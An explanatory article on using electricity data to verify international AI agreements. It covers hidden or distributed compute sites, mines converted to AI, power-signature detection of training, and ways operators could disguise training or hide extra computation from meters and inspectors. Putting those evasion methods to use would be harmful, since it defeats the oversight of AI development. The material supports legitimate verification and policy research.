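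Some proposed agreements would need inspectors to find much smaller AI sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, five of which use power monitoring to look for hidden sites. Only two of those five set a threshold. *A Narrow Path* (2025) would require a licence for 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and ban anything above 10¹⁹. At the H100's 16-bit rate, those limits equal about 100 and 10,000 chips, which draw about 140 kW and 14 MW. A site at the licensing threshold would therefore draw about as much power as the Kuwaiti home mine. A draft treaty from 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would monitor any group of 16 H100s, which draws about 22 kW, roughly as much as six S21s. At that size, an AI site is as easy to hide as a small mine, and its owner has less reason to steal electricity.

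A developer could also divide a large training run among small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 100,000 H100s at 20 sites. Each site would have 5,000 chips and draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart consider this too little to reveal a secret data centre. Training across distant sites is slower because the chips have to exchange data over longer connections, but they argue that even if it cost 30% more, a government set on breaking an agreement could easily afford it.

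The problem gets worse as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computation per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. After three years at that rate, the 6-megawatt site would need only 1.5 megawatts for the same computation. Enforcing an agreement with a fixed limit on computation would therefore require detecting smaller and smaller loads.

### When the utility is helping to hide the site

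Miners usually hide from the utility, which loses money when they steal power and so has reason to look for them. But a government that breaks an international agreement may own the utility. It could order the utility to connect the site, leave the site out of its published accounts and withhold its records from inspectors. Every method that relies on the utility's data would then fail.

Wasil and colleagues class energy monitoring among the methods a country can use without the other side's permission, because spies could obtain grid data. Koopmanschap and Barten say it needs the utility's cooperation. Both can be right, but stolen records are likely to be patchy, and a utility helping to hide the site could falsify them. Miners have operated inside Iranian power stations, which suggests that insiders can help hide a load even without a government order.

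A site with its own generators may not appear in the utility's records. Colossus 2 had no grid supply in May 2026 and ran on gas turbines, though outsiders could count the turbines. A government has options that are harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each able to supply tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. They think a state could secretly set up hundreds of megawatts of power for AI, though not easily.

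The supply of chips limits how much computing power anyone could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. They expect that researchers could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. At 1.4 kW each, a million chips would need 1.4 gigawatts. That limit is far too high to be reassuring, but better sales and customs records could lower it without anyone measuring electricity.

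### Mines that become AI sites

A mining company that moves into AI already has the large grid connection that might otherwise reveal a new site. The Energy Mag reports preliminary results from Cambridge's second survey, in which about 10% of miners had already allocated some power to AI or similar computing. Of the others, more than 40% were definitely exploring it, and only 10% said they definitely weren't. The results don't show how many megawatts miners have switched to these uses, and Alexander Neumueller, who presented them, warned that exploring AI doesn't commit a miner to building anything.

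TeraWulf set up its Lake Mariner site in New York State to mine bitcoin and later added buildings for AI. Epoch AI puts the power of the AI equipment there at 210 megawatts. That would run 60,000 S21 bitcoin miners with a combined hashrate of 12 EH/s. The site instead uses it to run chips equivalent to 293,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 12 hours at 40% utilisation with 8-bit numbers. Nobody could tell from a monthly electricity reading whether the power was going to mining or AI.

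The change wouldn't be noticeable in Bitcoin network data either. Losing 12 EH/s would reduce a 1,000 EH/s network by 1.2%, less than the random variation in a week's blocks. But a company that is mining can prove it with its pool's record of its hashes. Inspectors could divide the site's power by its machines' energy per hash to get the expected hash rate, then ask the pool whether it received that much work.

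Inspectors would also have to look at the machines. If they used the average of 28.2 J/TH from Cambridge's 2024 survey, they would expect about 7.4 EH/s from 210 megawatts. Antminer S21s could produce that with 130 megawatts, leaving 80 megawatts for something else. AI companies have no equivalent of a mining pool that could confirm their work.

Converting a mine to AI computing also leaves visible signs. Mining machines can run in basic buildings and tolerate power cuts, while AI servers usually need better cooling, faster networks and more reliable power. Inspectors could therefore look for new chillers and fibre connections at a mine. They could also check whether it still switches off when electricity is expensive or the bitcoin price falls, though genuine miners with fixed power contracts may keep running too.

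### Training or serving users?

An agreement might allow a site to serve users but not to train new models, so inspectors would need to tell the two apart. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether they could do this by measuring electric current. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. The chip trained or ran 17 language models, or did one of 25 other things, such as sitting idle. A classifier put 97% of the recordings in the right category (training, serving or non-AI work), even for models it hadn't seen.

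Training is recognisable because the chip's power dips briefly each time it updates the model's parameters, which it does regularly. During an update, the chip mostly moves data to and from memory. Serving users involves no such update. Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised the training in four ways, each slowing it by 28% to 69%. For three of the disguises, a classifier given no earlier examples of the one being tested still caught at least 99% of the training. For the fourth, it caught 48% to 88%, or at least 98% once they added a rule to detect the dip.

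The probe has to be next to the chip, so this method only works at sites that inspectors already know about and can enter. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers a single meter on the cable into a building. Thousands of chips training one model work in step, computing and then exchanging results in a cycle that takes about a second. Power drops by around 30% during the exchange, so the building's load has a regular pulse. The pulse speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links get congested, and the paper's method tracks these changes.

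In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute periods when the site was only serving users. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. A utility's smart meter often averages over 15 minutes, 1,800 times that limit, which erases the pulse.

A false-alarm rate of 1% would mean about three alarms a day at an innocent site, so Kimpson and colleagues combined the results from many periods. With this change, about one innocent site in a thousand would trigger a false alarm in a day. The most effective of eight disguises avoided detection for a full day in 13% of runs. It also made learning less efficient, and in a test with a small language model, the operator needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality.

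All the power data in that study came from a computer model, and nobody has published a test on a real AI site. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part of the model on published measurements, but they had to design the part for serving users themselves and haven't checked it against real readings. Other work that repeats regularly, such as processing a large batch of requests, could also set off the detector. Some owners may hide the pulse unintentionally by installing equipment to smooth rapid swings in power, which grid operators dislike. In the simulations, removing most of the pulse near its usual frequency cut the detection rate to between 45% and 63%.

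### Checking a declared site

Inspectors have an easier task at a declared site, where they can check whether the power use matches the work the owner reports. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current of one H200 while it was idle or serving a small language model, then flagged anything that looked different, so the method needs no examples of training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods with hidden training, found all 188 training episodes on the test day, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

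The weak point is the reference recording. If the operator secretly trains while inspectors make it, the detector will treat training as normal. Adding 18 periods of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold stopped the detector from catching one form of hidden training altogether, and no alarms revealed the problem. Utilities that compare power use with a year earlier can likewise miss miners who were already running then.

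Even a perfect meter leaves room for extra work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much computation an operator could add without using more energy than the declared work might plausibly need. Ignoring the limit on machine time, the formula is

hidden work = (declared work × range of its energy cost + slack in overheads) ÷ lowest energy cost of hidden work.

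Suppose an operator declares 100 units of work that could each use from 0.8 to 1.2 joules, depending on the data and the chip's settings. Inspectors have to accept any total up to 120 joules. If the operator does the work with 80 joules, the remaining 40 are enough for 80 hidden units at 0.5 joules each.

Using measurements from Nvidia's older A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that hidden work could reach 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The ratio can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. The 1.16 figure combines several worst cases that might not be possible together, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy still hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. Re-running the declared work and adding other restrictions lowers the limit to 0.059. If that fraction applied to the 100-megawatt H100 site, its owner could still hide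 10²⁵ FLOP in about four weeks.

### What the proposals would use electricity for

Given these limits, most proposals use electricity data alongside other evidence. Wasil and colleagues list energy monitoring as one of ten methods and would estimate a site's computation from its energy use, but accept that this may reveal only large violations. Scher and Thiergart would compare a known site's power draw with what its declared chips should use. They warn that this is difficult if the site mixes old and new chips, or AI computers and other computers.

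Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose power sensors inside known AI data centres as one of six independent layers of checks. Inspectors would re-run samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, then use the sensors to check that the declared work accounts for all the computation. The proposal covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months, not smaller ones.

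| Proposal or review | What it would measure | Size or threshold | What electricity leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Energy reaching a site | Large violations, with no figure in megawatts | Small, scattered or disguised sites |
| Scher and Thiergart | Loads on the grid, and power at known sites | 6 MW is too little to reveal a secret site | Which chips a mixed site is using |
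| Baker and colleagues | Power inside known AI sites | Thousands of chips for several months | Whether the declared work really ran, and whether other sites exist |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Utility records | 10 MW is visible, but 1 MW looks ordinary | Whether a large load is AI |

Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should track chips instead of looking for data centres. Fewer than 20 factories can make AI chips, so inspectors could follow each chip from production. Looking for data centres would also take them to many sites with no AI chips, since AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' power when Scher and Thiergart wrote. But tracking wouldn't account for chips already sold, so inspectors would still have to search for those.

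Electricity use is much better at showing that a site is switched off. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an owner could prove that chips aren't training anything by disconnecting them and letting inspectors check the site's power draw. A site that draws almost no power can do almost no computation, whatever chips it has. Inspectors would only have to rule out generators and other hidden power supplies.

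### Reporting duties and objections

Some governments already collect data on data centres' electricity use. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires annual reports from data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment. That is enough power to run about 400 H100s, which would take two years to compute 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. The reports cover topics such as energy, water and waste heat, but not whether the site trains AI models. The directive protects trade secrets and exempts data centres used only for defence or civil protection.

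Utilities could compare these reports with their own customer lists. A building that uses a steady 2 megawatts, has no obvious industrial purpose and has filed no report would be worth a visit. This comparison would cost little and could find owners who ignore the rules, but it depends on an honest utility and wouldn't find an exempt military site.

The United States has less data to draw on. The courts blocked the Energy Information Administration's compulsory survey of cryptocurrency miners, and in April 2026 the agency had only voluntary pilot studies of data centres under way. A 2023 executive order temporarily required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, however little electricity the training used.

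Secrecy is a serious objection to closer monitoring. Scher and Thiergart note that a duty to disclose every data centre above, say, 5 megawatts would include those that run a government's classified networks. Measurements can also leak commercial secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that has used physical signals from chips to recover the design and parameters of AI models and to reconstruct users' text. A probe fast enough to identify training might therefore reveal information the owner has a legitimate reason to protect. A meter on the whole building would reveal less, though it would still show when the company was training.

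Baker and colleagues add that monitoring could concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever runs it. They recommend limiting monitoring to large-scale computation, having all sides vet the sensors, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

The cost of metering depends mainly on where the meters are installed. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that the world had a few million high-performance AI chips, and that making enough sensors for them could take from many months to a couple of years. Epoch AI's count has since reached 20.2 million. One meter per building would be far cheaper, but inspectors would also need tamper-proof enclosures and trusted computers for re-running the declared work. Baker and colleagues say much of this technology has yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent.
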